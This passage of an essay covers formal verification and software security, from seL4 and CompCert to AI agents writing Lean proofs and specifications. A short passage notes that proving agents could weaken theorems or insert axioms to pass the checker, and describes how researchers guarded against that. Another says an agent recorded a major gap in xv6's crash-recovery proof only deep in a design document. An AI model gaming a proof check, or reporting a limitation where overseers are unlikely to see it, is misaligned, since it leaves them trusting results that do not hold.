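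The maintainers of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, cite this kind of flaw as a reason not to translate their existing C code. Linuxiac's *systemd Embraces Rust but Draws the Line at Core Libraries* reports that their main attack surface is the handling of file paths, so a new language would not fix much by itself. LWN's *Systemd adds support for components written in Rust* reports that they do allow Rust for new components that nothing else depends on. This is close to Google's policy of writing new code in a different language and leaving the old code in place.

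Unsafe sections and borrowed code also remain. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is unsafe, much the same as in Android, and most of those sections are single lines that handle a pointer from C++ or call a C library. Bun's reviewing agents caught one mistake in which the Rust code freed memory right after asking a C library to close a connection, when the library was about to use that memory. The compiler had not detected the mistake. Rust also does not protect Bun from flaws in the large C and C++ components it still contains, including SQLite, a database, and JavaScriptCore, the engine that runs JavaScript in Apple's Safari browser.

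Even mature Rust code written for security has flaws other than memory-safety errors. Phoronix's *Rustls 0.23.46 Released With Four Security Fixes* lists four vulnerabilities fixed in one release of Rustls, a library that encrypts internet connections. OpenAI reported two of them. One of the four let a stranger make the program set aside up to a gigabyte of memory before proving who they were, in a feature that is off by default. Another could write a connection's secret keys to a log file. Neither involved a memory-safety error, and recognizing the second as a flaw requires knowing that the keys are supposed to stay secret.

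## What a proof of security establishes

Rust's compiler could not stop Rustls from writing secret keys to a log file, because the language has no rule against it. But someone could write such a rule and prove mathematically that a program obeys it, which is called formal verification. In principle, this method can exclude any mistake that people can describe exactly. Engineers have used it on several real systems, and most of the flaws found later in those systems were in code that the proofs did not cover.

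### A proof about a bank account

The idea of proving programs correct is almost as old as computers. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, credits Alan Turing with showing in 1948 how to do this for a small program. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published a set of rules for such proofs. Tušil, in *A few notes on Tony Hoare's 1969 paper*, quotes Hoare's claim that people can in principle work out everything a program does from its text by "purely deductive reasoning".

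Hoare's rules apply to statements with three parts. The precondition is what must be true before the code runs, and the postcondition is what will be true afterwards. For a withdrawal from a bank account, they might be:

- Precondition: the balance and the amount are both zero or more.
- Code: if the amount is no larger than the balance, subtract it from the balance.
- Postcondition: the new balance is at least zero and no higher than the old one.

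The proof has two cases. If the amount is larger than the balance, the code does nothing, so the balance stays the same and is still at least zero. Otherwise the new balance is the old one minus the amount. It is at least zero because the amount was no larger than the balance. It is no higher than before because the amount was not negative. The two cases cover every possible balance and amount, far more than anyone could test.

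The precondition and postcondition together are the specification, and this one has gaps. Code that does nothing also satisfies it. A better postcondition would require the balance to fall by exactly the amount whenever there is enough money. The specification also doesn't limit who may make a withdrawal, so a program could let strangers empty the account and still meet it. Proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", as seL4's developers warn about their own verified software.

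The precondition can also fail. If another part of the program passes an amount of −500, the code adds 500 to the account. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to amounts that are not negative.

Everything else the proof depends on is its trusted base. Suppose two people each withdraw 80 at the same moment from an account holding 100. Both copies of the code may check the balance before either subtracts, which leaves −60. The proof assumed that nothing else changes the balance while the code runs. It also relied on the compiler, the processor and the program that checked the proof.

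For larger programs, people write proofs in a proof assistant, software that checks every step. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because somebody supplies a proof for one particular program.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel that a team in Australia proved correct in 2009. It is a microkernel, so it contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. This design kept seL4 to 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

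Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe three versions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, but not how.
2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote it as a prototype in the programming language Haskell and translated it automatically into the proof assistant.
3. The C version is the kernel that runs. Programmers wrote it by hand, following the prototype.

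One proof shows that the executable version does only what the abstract specification allows, and another shows that the C version does only what the executable version allows. Anyone who wants to know how the kernel behaves can therefore study the abstract specification, which is a third as long as the C code.

The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Most of the work in the first stage of the proof went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that remain true through every kernel operation. One invariant is that any reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type.

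Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, students and other developers had found 16 defects in it. Verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple mistakes such as typos, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability.

If the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 never crashes, never gets stuck in a loop and never writes past the end of a buffer. The team later proved that it can stop one program from changing another's data, reading its secrets or taking its resources. A separate tool proves that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the proofs have grown to well over a million lines and that the kernel runs in mass-produced electric cars. The proofs cover the kernel only when it runs on a single processor core.

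Changes to the kernel require changes to the proof. A new call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to re-verify. Large new features, including interrupts and address spaces, took 1.5 to 2 person-years to re-verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and took about a person-year to re-verify. Heiser adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would need roughly a hundred times the work.

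seL4's developers say that since 2009 nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. Over the same period they have found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the trusted base includes about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware. It also includes the functions that manage the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

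In July 2026 one of these assumptions turned out to be false. The release notes for seL4 16.0.0 (2026) describe a critical flaw in all earlier versions on some 32-bit Arm processors, in both verified and unverified configurations. A program with enough privileges could crash the whole system by making the kernel run a cache operation on memory that was no longer available. Klein and colleagues had written in 2009 that the proof holds only if the kernel uses such operations correctly, so the flaw was in a part they had marked as unproved. The same release fixed a flaw that let attackers run their own code inside the kernel, but only in an unverified configuration.

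### CompCert and the compiler tests of 2011

Compilers are part of the trusted base of most software, and they have bugs too. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs that have only one correct result. Generating such programs is difficult because the C standard leaves the outcome undefined in 191 situations and allows several outcomes in 52 others. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

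Researchers tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found six errors that produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the source text. In one, CompCert compiled a comparison of −1 with a number that was always 0 or 1 as a comparison of unsigned numbers, which cannot be negative, so the result was wrong.

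In two other cases, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for the PowerPC processor's format. The compiler's mathematical description of the processor omitted that limit, so the proof did not rule out the mistake. The next tool in the build process rejected the instruction.

Every other compiler had bugs in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but CompCert had none there. The developers then extended the proof to more of the front end. Csmith ran for about six processor-years on the newer version without finding any wrong code. Csmith didn't generate programs with text strings, fractional numbers or dynamic memory, but the result is still good evidence that the proof made a difference, because Csmith found bugs in all the unverified compilers.

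### Bugs around verified distributed systems

Proofs have also covered distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it even when messages go missing. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017).

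Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk. Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers each message exactly once. The real system used UDP, which can lose or repeat messages, and a repeated message could overwrite new data with old. In Verdi, a client could put a line break and a second command inside the name of a piece of data, and the server would run that command, as in SQL injection.

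Three bugs were in the verification tools, and the other two were in specifications. One of the tool bugs made IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs if the operating system interrupted verification at the wrong moment. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once, so a duplicated message could make it repeat a request.

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols by which the computers agree, although the researchers looked there specifically. Mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the results suggest that the proofs worked where they applied. They also indicate where to test a verified system, because the bugs were in shim layers, specifications and tools that were typically only a few hundred lines long. The researchers' testing kit for those parts can detect 13 of the 16.

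### The WPA2 handshake

WPA2 is the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. Researchers at Stanford had published a proof in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can confirm who the other is. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of the Belgian university KU Leuven broke WPA2 without contradicting that proof:

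1. The laptop receives the third message, installs the key and starts numbering its encrypted packets.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The access point assumes that the third one got lost and sends it again.
3. The laptop installs the same key a second time and starts numbering from the beginning again.
4. The laptop now encrypts new packets with a key and number that it has already used.

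The key and packet number together determine a stream of bits, and the laptop encrypts a message by combining it with that stream. If two messages share a stream, combining the two encrypted messages cancels the stream out. An attacker who can guess one message can then work out the other.

The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem is still true. The proof's model left out when the laptop installs the key and how it numbers packets afterwards. The repair stopped devices from reinstalling a key already in use.

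### Spectre and Meltdown

A proof about software also depends on a description of the processor. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that nearly all such descriptions had left out.

Suppose a program checks that a position is inside a list before reading the item there. Someone can prove that the program never reads beyond the end of the list. But to save time, the processor predicts the result of the check and carries on. In a Spectre attack, the attacker first supplies many valid positions, so that the processor comes to predict success, and then an invalid one. The processor reads a secret from beyond the list and uses it to choose which other data to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the loaded data stays in the cache. The attacker works out the secret by measuring which data is now quick to read.

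Meltdown worked similarly on many Intel processors. It let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory because the processor briefly used forbidden data before blocking access to it.

The proof that the program never reads beyond the list still holds for the program's official results, which don't include how long each step takes. seL4's developers say that its proof of confidentiality also does not cover leaks through timing, and that their model of the hardware omits some of the ways information can escape. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on preventing timing leaks and on proving that the prevention works.

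### Verified cryptography

Cryptographic code suits verification because mathematical standards define what it should compute. HACL\*, a verified library, supplies code to Firefox and Linux. Bhargavan (2026) reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that developers generate its 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source code. Another 1,800 lines are unverified connecting code. Most of the bugs users have found in nine years were in the connecting code. The developers also twice found mistakes in the specifications.

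Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also makes libcrux, a newer Rust library that is only partly verified. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that read the bytes of numbers in the wrong order on some machines and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

The two sides disagree about the rest. In February Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, disputes this. "CE Labs" is its name for Cryspen. Kobeissi counts four flaws in verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on keys meant to resist quantum computers. Code that matches a wrong specification is wrong even if somebody has proved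 it correct, and correct code cannot be validly proved to match that specification.

Another of the four was a wrong description of multiplication that some proofs assumed to be true. This is serious because a false assumption can make false statements provable. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had raised the count to 16 vulnerabilities across six projects. It also argued that the tool Cryspen uses to translate Rust into the proof language has gaps. If so, a proof about the translated code might not apply to the Rust code that runs.

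Sorting the flaws by where they were gives this table:

| Systems | Unverified code | Specifications, assumptions, proofs or tools |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert in 2011, wrong-code errors and the PowerPC cases | 6 | 2 |
| Three distributed systems, 2017 | 11 | 5 |
| Cryspen's libraries, by Kobeissi's count of 13 | 9 | 4 |
| seL4, security flaws fixed in July 2026 | 1 | 2 |

The table has no column for code that violates a correct specification despite a valid proof, because that cannot happen. A proof helps by reducing the places where flaws can be, so anyone searching a verified system for flaws, with or without AI, can concentrate on the places where they can still be.

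### A trusted website

The program in Saxe's example, which runs data from a trusted website, can fail in the same way as the withdrawal of −500. The proof is correct, but it assumes the data is safe, so it no longer applies once criminals take over the website.

Developers could have the program check the data before running it, and prove that the check never lets unsafe data through. This works if the data is simple enough to check. The Linux kernel also checks eBPF programs before running them, but nobody has proved the whole checker correct, and bugs in it have let unsafe programs through. Developers could instead accept only data that carries the website's digital signature, but they would have to assume that nobody has stolen the signing key. Each design replaces one assumption with another that is easier to defend.

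Saxe thinks some assumptions will always remain, because modern programs are parts of larger systems run by organisations that don't share their code, so no single developer can prove anything about the whole. Anjana Rajan likewise warned in a talk at the seL4 Summit 2026 that a system may remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved.

### The dispute over program proof

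Computer scientists argued about these limits long before anyone had verified a large program. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem partly because colleagues read its proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, finding mistakes as they do so. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the error.

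They wrote that nobody would do this for a proof about a program, because such proofs are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier, gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", and has to accept the result on faith. They doubted this would ever happen, and thought the message for real programs would always be "NOT VERIFIED".

They also raised two objections that do not depend on anyone reading proofs. People's wishes for a program are informal and its specification is formal, so no proof can cover the step from one to the other. Real programs also change constantly, and a proof about one version might not help with the next.

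Many practitioners liked the article. Allan Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, wrote in *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that it was the first article in the journal he had enjoyed since 1973. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport disagreed in another *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later wrote that the article made excellent observations but contrasted sensible engineering with a view that only the most naive supporters of verification held.

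seL4 has since disproved the prediction that nobody could verify a working system. Its proof has fewer lines per line of code than the imaginary one, 23 instead of 67. Hardly anyone could read all of it, but a program checks every step, and a small independent checker can repeat the work. People still have to read the specification, which is much shorter. The concern about change was partly right, since re-verifying seL4 took anywhere from less than a week to two person-years, depending on the change. The objection about informal wishes still stands. Heiser accepts that nobody can prove that a specification has all the properties that people expect of it.

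The philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical claim in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which have physical effects when a computer runs them. On this view, a completely reliable method of guaranteeing what a program will do is "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ladkin's *Fetzer* (2019) refutes in a few lines the claim that program verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and every program meets a specification that is always true, so verification is possible in at least one case. But meeting such a specification guarantees nothing about what the computer will do, which was Fetzer's main concern. A later writer on the history of computing, egdaylight, thinks most verification researchers have never taken that concern seriously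 and often say "program" when they mean a mathematical description of one.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, treats the physical computer as one of several assumptions that engineers have to justify, though not necessarily by proof. seL4's developers agree that proof cannot absolutely guarantee anything about the physical world. Fetzer's argument therefore rules out certainty about a running machine, and Spectre and Meltdown illustrate why. But engineers can't be certain that a bridge will stand either, and they still find calculations useful. Fetzer's argument is no reason to expect verified programs to have as many flaws as others, and Csmith's tests of CompCert suggest they have fewer.

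### Software that became reliable without proof

In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) asked why software had become so reliable when hardly anybody had proved anything about it. Twenty years earlier, experts had warned that unreliable programs would severely limit the size and ambition of software. Professionally written programs still had between one and ten errors per thousand lines. Yet telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code, and only ten or so of the several thousand deaths linked to computers came from software errors.

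Hoare's answer was partly good management, especially reviews at which programmers had to justify their designs to colleagues. Another part was testing, which works best as a check on how a team writes code. Hoare thought that a team that finds a bug should also look for the fault in how it works, as a factory checks its production line when it finds a faulty product. Gaynor now makes a similar argument about vulnerabilities. Engineers also added safeguards in case something went wrong. Proof had contributed indirectly, by giving programmers clearer ways to think about what their code should do.

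Hoare was more puzzled by the success of debugging, in which programmers fix each error they come across, because people cannot control mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite them. He suggested that there may be two kinds of mosquito, a vicious kind that bites at once and a gentle kind that hardly ever bites. Swatting the vicious ones would let people live comfortably among a much larger number of gentle ones.

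This explains why software can be reliable, but reliability doesn't make it secure, because attackers look for bugs that ordinary users rarely encounter and trigger them on purpose. The SACK flaw in OpenBSD caused no known trouble for 27 years, but anyone who knew about it could have crashed the machine at any time. Programs can therefore work well for decades without proof and still contain many flaws that an attacker could use.

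## How AI changes the cost of proof

A proof can exclude many of the flaws that attackers look for, but few programs have one, mainly because people had to write the proofs by hand. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that the proof of the seL4 kernel took half a person-day per line of kernel code, and guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. He argues that bugs in most systems cost less than proofs would. Developers have even less reason to pay for proofs because users bear most of the cost of bugs. Changing a program can also mean repairing its proof, which took up to two person-years for some new features of seL4.

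### A prover that nobody has to trust

AI models often make mistakes and present them with confidence. This matters less in a proof, because the proof assistant's checker rejects any invalid step, and the model can then try again. The checker can be as small as a few thousand lines of code, according to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026). Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Other programmers have written their own versions of Lean's checker, and when two versions disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug (Lean, 2026). AI systems have already used Lean to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades (de Moura, 2026).

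The checker confirms only that a proof is valid for the theorem it is given. An agent that can edit the files could weaken the theorem, or add the hard part as an axiom, which is a statement the checker accepts without proof. Anyone who uses AI-written proofs therefore has to make sure the agent has done neither. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) accepted a proof only if the agent had left the theorem unchanged, byte for byte, and had used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

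### Scores on program proofs

*VERINA* (2025) is a set of 189 small programs in Lean, none longer than 38 lines. The conference version (Ye, 2026) reports that the best model at first, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but valid proofs for only 4.9%. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* later reported that the company's system had settled 183 of the 189 cases, proving 160 correct and 23 false. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* has since reported a score of 100% for that company's system, Aleph.

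VeriContest is a collection of 1,007 programming-contest problems in Rust. Given one attempt at each proof, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 14%. In October 2026 Serbanuta and colleagues, who work at the company that makes the prover they used, had Claude Opus 5.5 prove all 1,325 theorems they derived from the problems. This took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof. The results are not directly comparable, because Opus used a different proof system and could revise its work after each failed check. But when the researchers tested Opus in the original system on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, it failed on only one.

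Larger projects are harder for AI agents to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module projects, asking them to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. The specifications it missed tended to depend on the same few invariants, which it had not discovered. In the completed projects, agents had nearly always built a shared library of intermediate results. The agents had only 90 minutes per project, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so today's scores are probably higher.

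Agents also score lower when they must decide what to prove. In *VeriBench*, where part of the score depends on whether an agent's own theorems cover the reference theorems, OpenAI's Codex scored 0.42 out of 1 and Claude Code scored 0.36.

### A kernel verified in 102 days

Agents have also verified the kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that universities use for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and was not designed to be verified. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* how they directed Claude agents to prove it correct in 102 days. The AI subscriptions cost under $3,000, not counting rented computers or the two researchers' time.

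The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of specifications and proofs, or 190 for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4. The proof is long partly because it covers the compiled program instruction by instruction, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. It also covers several processor cores running at once, interrupts and power failures.

The main theorem specifies what can appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the only possible output is `hello world` or one of a list of errors. Proving this required showing that the kernel starts programs correctly, manages memory and recovers its files after a crash. The theorem does not guarantee that the system ever responds. It also does not rule out one program obtaining another's secrets, which is a large gap for a security proof.

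The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel. One let the processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program after the kernel had loaded a new one. The emulator that developers use to test xv6 never does this, but real hardware can.

Most repairs to the proof were quick. The researchers moved it to a new version of the kernel 26 times, and even a small edit could shift addresses throughout the compiled program. The median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took about 12 hours because the new code also changed the specification.

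The agents still needed expert direction. They were poor at choosing abstractions, and at first described every file operation in terms of raw blocks on the disk. The proofs became manageable only after the researchers made the agents define files and directories. Several times, agents spent days adding intermediate results without getting closer to the goal. The researchers then discarded the work and started again with more precise instructions. The project therefore shows that two specialists can now do what once took a large team, but not that a company without specialists could.

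### Whether verification will become ordinary

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that formal verification would go mainstream, for three reasons:

1. AI will make proofs vastly cheaper.
2. People will want proofs of AI-written code so that they can stop reviewing it.
3. The precision of the checker makes up for the unreliability of the models.

Evidence from 2026 supports the prediction about cost, at least for the labour of proving. Design and specification have also become cheaper, but by less.

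The hope that proofs will end review is harder to support, because someone still has to review what the proof establishes. xv6's main theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, about 70% of the kernel's length, plus an existing description of the processor. Around 3,000 lines describe memory and devices, so proofs of other software could reuse them, but the remaining 1,600 or so mostly define what the screen may show. Reading the definitions is far less work than reading the proof, but not far less than reading the code.

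Developers also have cheaper alternatives, such as tests and AI code review, and users still bear much of the cost of bugs. Kleppmann expects attitudes will soon hold verification back more than technology does. Interest in verification is growing from a small base. Lean's installations rose from about 200,000 in February 2026 to 250,000 in June, though many mathematicians use it too. Amazon has verified the engine in its Cedar system that decides who may access what, and Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library.

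De Moura expects developers to rebuild the most important software layer by layer, starting with cryptography, basic libraries, storage, the code that reads files and messages, and compilers. His argument depends on verified parts fitting together. Many bugs today come from mismatched assumptions between components, and he argues that proofs against a shared specification rule out such bugs.

xv6 provides a test of this. The code that prints the kernel's messages and the code that prints users' output each had a valid proof. But each proof assumed that no other code was using the same output device, so the agents could not combine them. The mismatch was a real bug that could lose output. Proof did catch it, as de Moura would expect, but only because somebody attempted a proof of the whole system.

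Kleppmann's third reason applies only to proofs. A precise checker doesn't protect against a wrong specification, and Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to getting the specification right.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a function that sorts a list, and specifies only that no item in the output may be larger than an item after it. A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items to compare. The proof is trivial, and the checker accepts it.

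If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order and as long as the input, the function could return a list of zeros. The programmer also has to require that the output be a permutation of the input, meaning it contains the same items, each appearing as often as before. The only acceptable output for [3, 1, 2] is then [1, 2, 3].

The function could still be too slow to use. It might try every possible order until it found the right one, and 20 different items have about 2.4 billion billion orders. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes meet a specification with exponential-time algorithms when nothing limits the running time. On a server that sorts data from strangers, such a slow function would be a vulnerability, like the one in 2019 that let an attacker tie up OpenBSD's processor with a long list of holes.

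A real project has a similar gap. An AI agent converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean in about a week and wrote 32,000 lines of proof, according to AI Engineer (2026). The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for inputs smaller than one gibibyte. A compressor and decompressor that only copied their input would also satisfy this theorem, although they would fail zlib's existing tests, which the new version passed. The theorem also covers only compressed data that the matching compressor produced, but an attacker could send the decompressor anything.

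### How well AI writes specifications

De Moura argues that people discover wrong assumptions when they can't complete the proof. This works for a specification that requires too much, but it can miss one that requires too little, because that makes the proof easier.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found this pattern in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small tasks with specifications that people had written in Lean. They judged 80 of the specifications to be wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In 15 tasks, the specification had "P and Q" where it needed "if P, then Q". For example, "if the list is not empty, return its largest item" might become "the list is not empty, and the function returns its largest item", which no function can satisfy when the list is empty. When agents tried to prove programs correct, they noticed only about half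 of the flawed specifications. For most of the others, they produced valid proofs that programs met the flawed specification, more often when the mistake had weakened it.

The models did better than the people who wrote the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a reasonable specification for 98.8% of the tasks in at least one attempt. On the tasks without other defects, it completed the whole process from specification to proven program 96.2% of the time. In the benchmark's first evaluation, only one of 161 tasks was completed, though by a stricter standard. The best new system met that standard on 59 tasks. The models themselves judged whether their specifications were reasonable, and the researchers checked the strongest model's judgments.

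*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far lower figure for much the same tasks. It tested specifications on examples of right and wrong answers, and the best model of late 2025 passed on only 28% of 164 tasks. But a specification counted as accepting a right answer only if a model could prove that it did. Even for specifications written by human experts, the best model could prove this for every right answer in only 30% of tasks. Weak provers therefore account for much of the low score, which is a poor measure of how well models write specifications.

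Specifications are harder to write when the code is already wrong, which is the case that matters for finding vulnerabilities. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a plain-language requirement and a C program, without saying whether the program was correct. The researchers could confirm that the specification was faithful to the requirement for only about a quarter of the 903 incorrect programs. Between 4% and 9% of the incorrect programs, depending on the model, passed verification, and in most of these cases the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification. Current models may do considerably better, because the researchers had switched off extended reasoning and could not classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications.

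Specifications also failed in projects that relied on proofs throughout. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote verified security software, including an encoder for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The encoder passed its proofs but was correct for only one of the standard's parameter sets. Test data, connections to other implementations and human review caught errors that the proofs had missed.

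xv6's theorem about surviving crashes had a worse problem for a while. It assumed that the machine started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every restart, so it proved nothing about the user's files. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether every part of the project was finished.

### Large programs that already exist

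Programs such as Firefox and the Linux kernel are far larger than anything in these studies. Curl is smaller, at 176,000 lines, but would still need about 33 million lines of proof at xv6's ratio of proof to code. Checking that proof would take about a day and a half on the machine that checks xv6's in 81 minutes. The true figures could be much lower, since xv6's proof is unusually detailed and a later version in Lean is half as long and five times faster to check. The specification is a bigger obstacle, because somebody would have to state exactly what every feature should do and update that description as the program changed.

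Developers could instead prove a small core correct and use it to confine everything else. Developers of an autonomous helicopter used seL4's isolation proofs to show that untrusted components could not interfere with critical ones. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a sandbox to xv6 that runs any program, verified or not, but blocks system calls such as those that open or delete files. They proved that a program in the sandbox cannot damage the kernel, and can change a file only if another program has already opened it and passed it on.

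Verifying only the sandbox avoids specifying most of the software, but it protects only what lies outside the sandbox. An unverified program in xv6's sandbox can still write to the screen, so it could show a fake command prompt until the next restart. In a browser, a proven sandbox could keep a malicious page away from the computer's files, but a flaw in the unverified code that displays a bank's website could still expose the customer's account. Developers could shrink the unverified part by replacing libraries with verified versions one at a time, as de Moura proposes, starting with those whose behavior is already defined by public standards.

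They could also prove one simple property of all the code, such as memory safety. The same statement of the property applies to every program, so nobody has to describe what each feature is for. Such a proof would rule out the same flaws as a memory-safe language. In curl in 2026, those flaws were a small minority of the vulnerabilities, though they included the most serious one. To rule out the rest, somebody would have to specify what curl is supposed to do.

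## Rules that are not in the code and attacks that need no software flaw

Public standards define much of what curl has to do, so somebody could in principle write its specification. A hospital's records system is harder to specify, because who may see which record depends on how that hospital works, and its staff may never have written some of the rules down. Saxe thinks that, without human help, even superintelligent AI could not fix flaws that break such rules. Saxe also argues that fixing every software flaw would not stop cyberattacks, because many serious attacks do not use one.

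### The medical-records example

Saxe calls a bug easy if someone can find and fix it without knowing what the software is for or who should be allowed to do what. For example, writing past the end of a memory buffer is a mistake in any program. Saxe expects cheap AI to deal with such bugs. Hard bugs, in Saxe's sense, are mismatches between an organisation's rules and what its program does.

In Saxe's example, only doctors who are US citizens may see the patients' medical records in a database, but the program also lets in nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) who are US citizens. The same code would be correct in a hospital that allowed nurse practitioners to see the records, so an AI that reads only the code cannot tell whether this is a flaw.

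An AI that could also read the hospital's documents might do better, because it could compare any rule stated in a policy with the code and report a mismatch. In Anthropic's test on past bugs that broke unstated rules, the model found nearly twice as many bugs by reviewing the code when the researchers supplied the rules.

If no document states the rule, the AI could ask the staff or study who opens which records. But access logs record what the program allowed, which may not be what the hospital wanted. If a flaw has let nurse practitioners open records every day for five years, their access will look like normal practice in the logs. Staff may also disagree about the rule, especially if some of them depend on the access.

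Sometimes there is no rule to recover. The hospital may have written its policy before it employed any nurse practitioners, and nobody has decided whether to include them. Saxe expects some bugs to need a human decision about what the rules should be. An AI can notice the question and ask the right person. If it guesses wrong instead, it could expose private records or keep a nurse practitioner from checking a patient's allergies.

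How much this slows defenders depends on how many questions people still have to answer. A system with 20 roles and 200 kinds of record has 4,000 combinations of role and record. If documents already contain the answers for 95% of them, managers still have to decide the other 200, and more will come up as jobs and records change. That is a lot of work, but one hospital could do it. Developers could then put the rules in a single function and require every request to go through it, as Gaynor's team did with database queries. Saxe's example is therefore a strong objection to the idea that AI can fix everything by itself, but a weaker objection to the idea that AI can make such systems much more secure.

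### Flaws that span several organisations

Suppose the hospital's doctors log in through an identity company, and a billing firm fetches data from the records every night. The hospital can check its own code, but it cannot read the other companies' code, which they can change without notice. It has to assume that the identity company labels people as doctors only when they are. The identity company has to assume that the hospital reports everyone who leaves. The hospital and the identity company could each prove their own program correct under these assumptions, but a former doctor could still read the records if the hospital forgot to report the departure.

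The two halves of xv6's output code had a similar mismatch, which the researchers found because they had both halves and tried to combine the proofs. In the hospital's case, nobody has all the parts. Testing from outside does not solve the problem, because it only shows how the other companies' systems have answered so far. For the same reason, the developer in Saxe's trusted-website example cannot prove that the website is safe.

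Companies could narrow the gap by publishing exact specifications of their services, or by letting an AI auditor read every company's code without showing it to the others. Every company would have to agree, and the auditor would have to repeat the work after every change.

Attackers already use these links between companies. In 2025, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated cases in which attackers broke into software vendors, stole keys and access tokens, and used them to enter the systems of the vendors' customers (Kutscher, 2026, in *M-Trends 2026*). The attack could work even if a customer's own software had no flaws, because the keys were valid.

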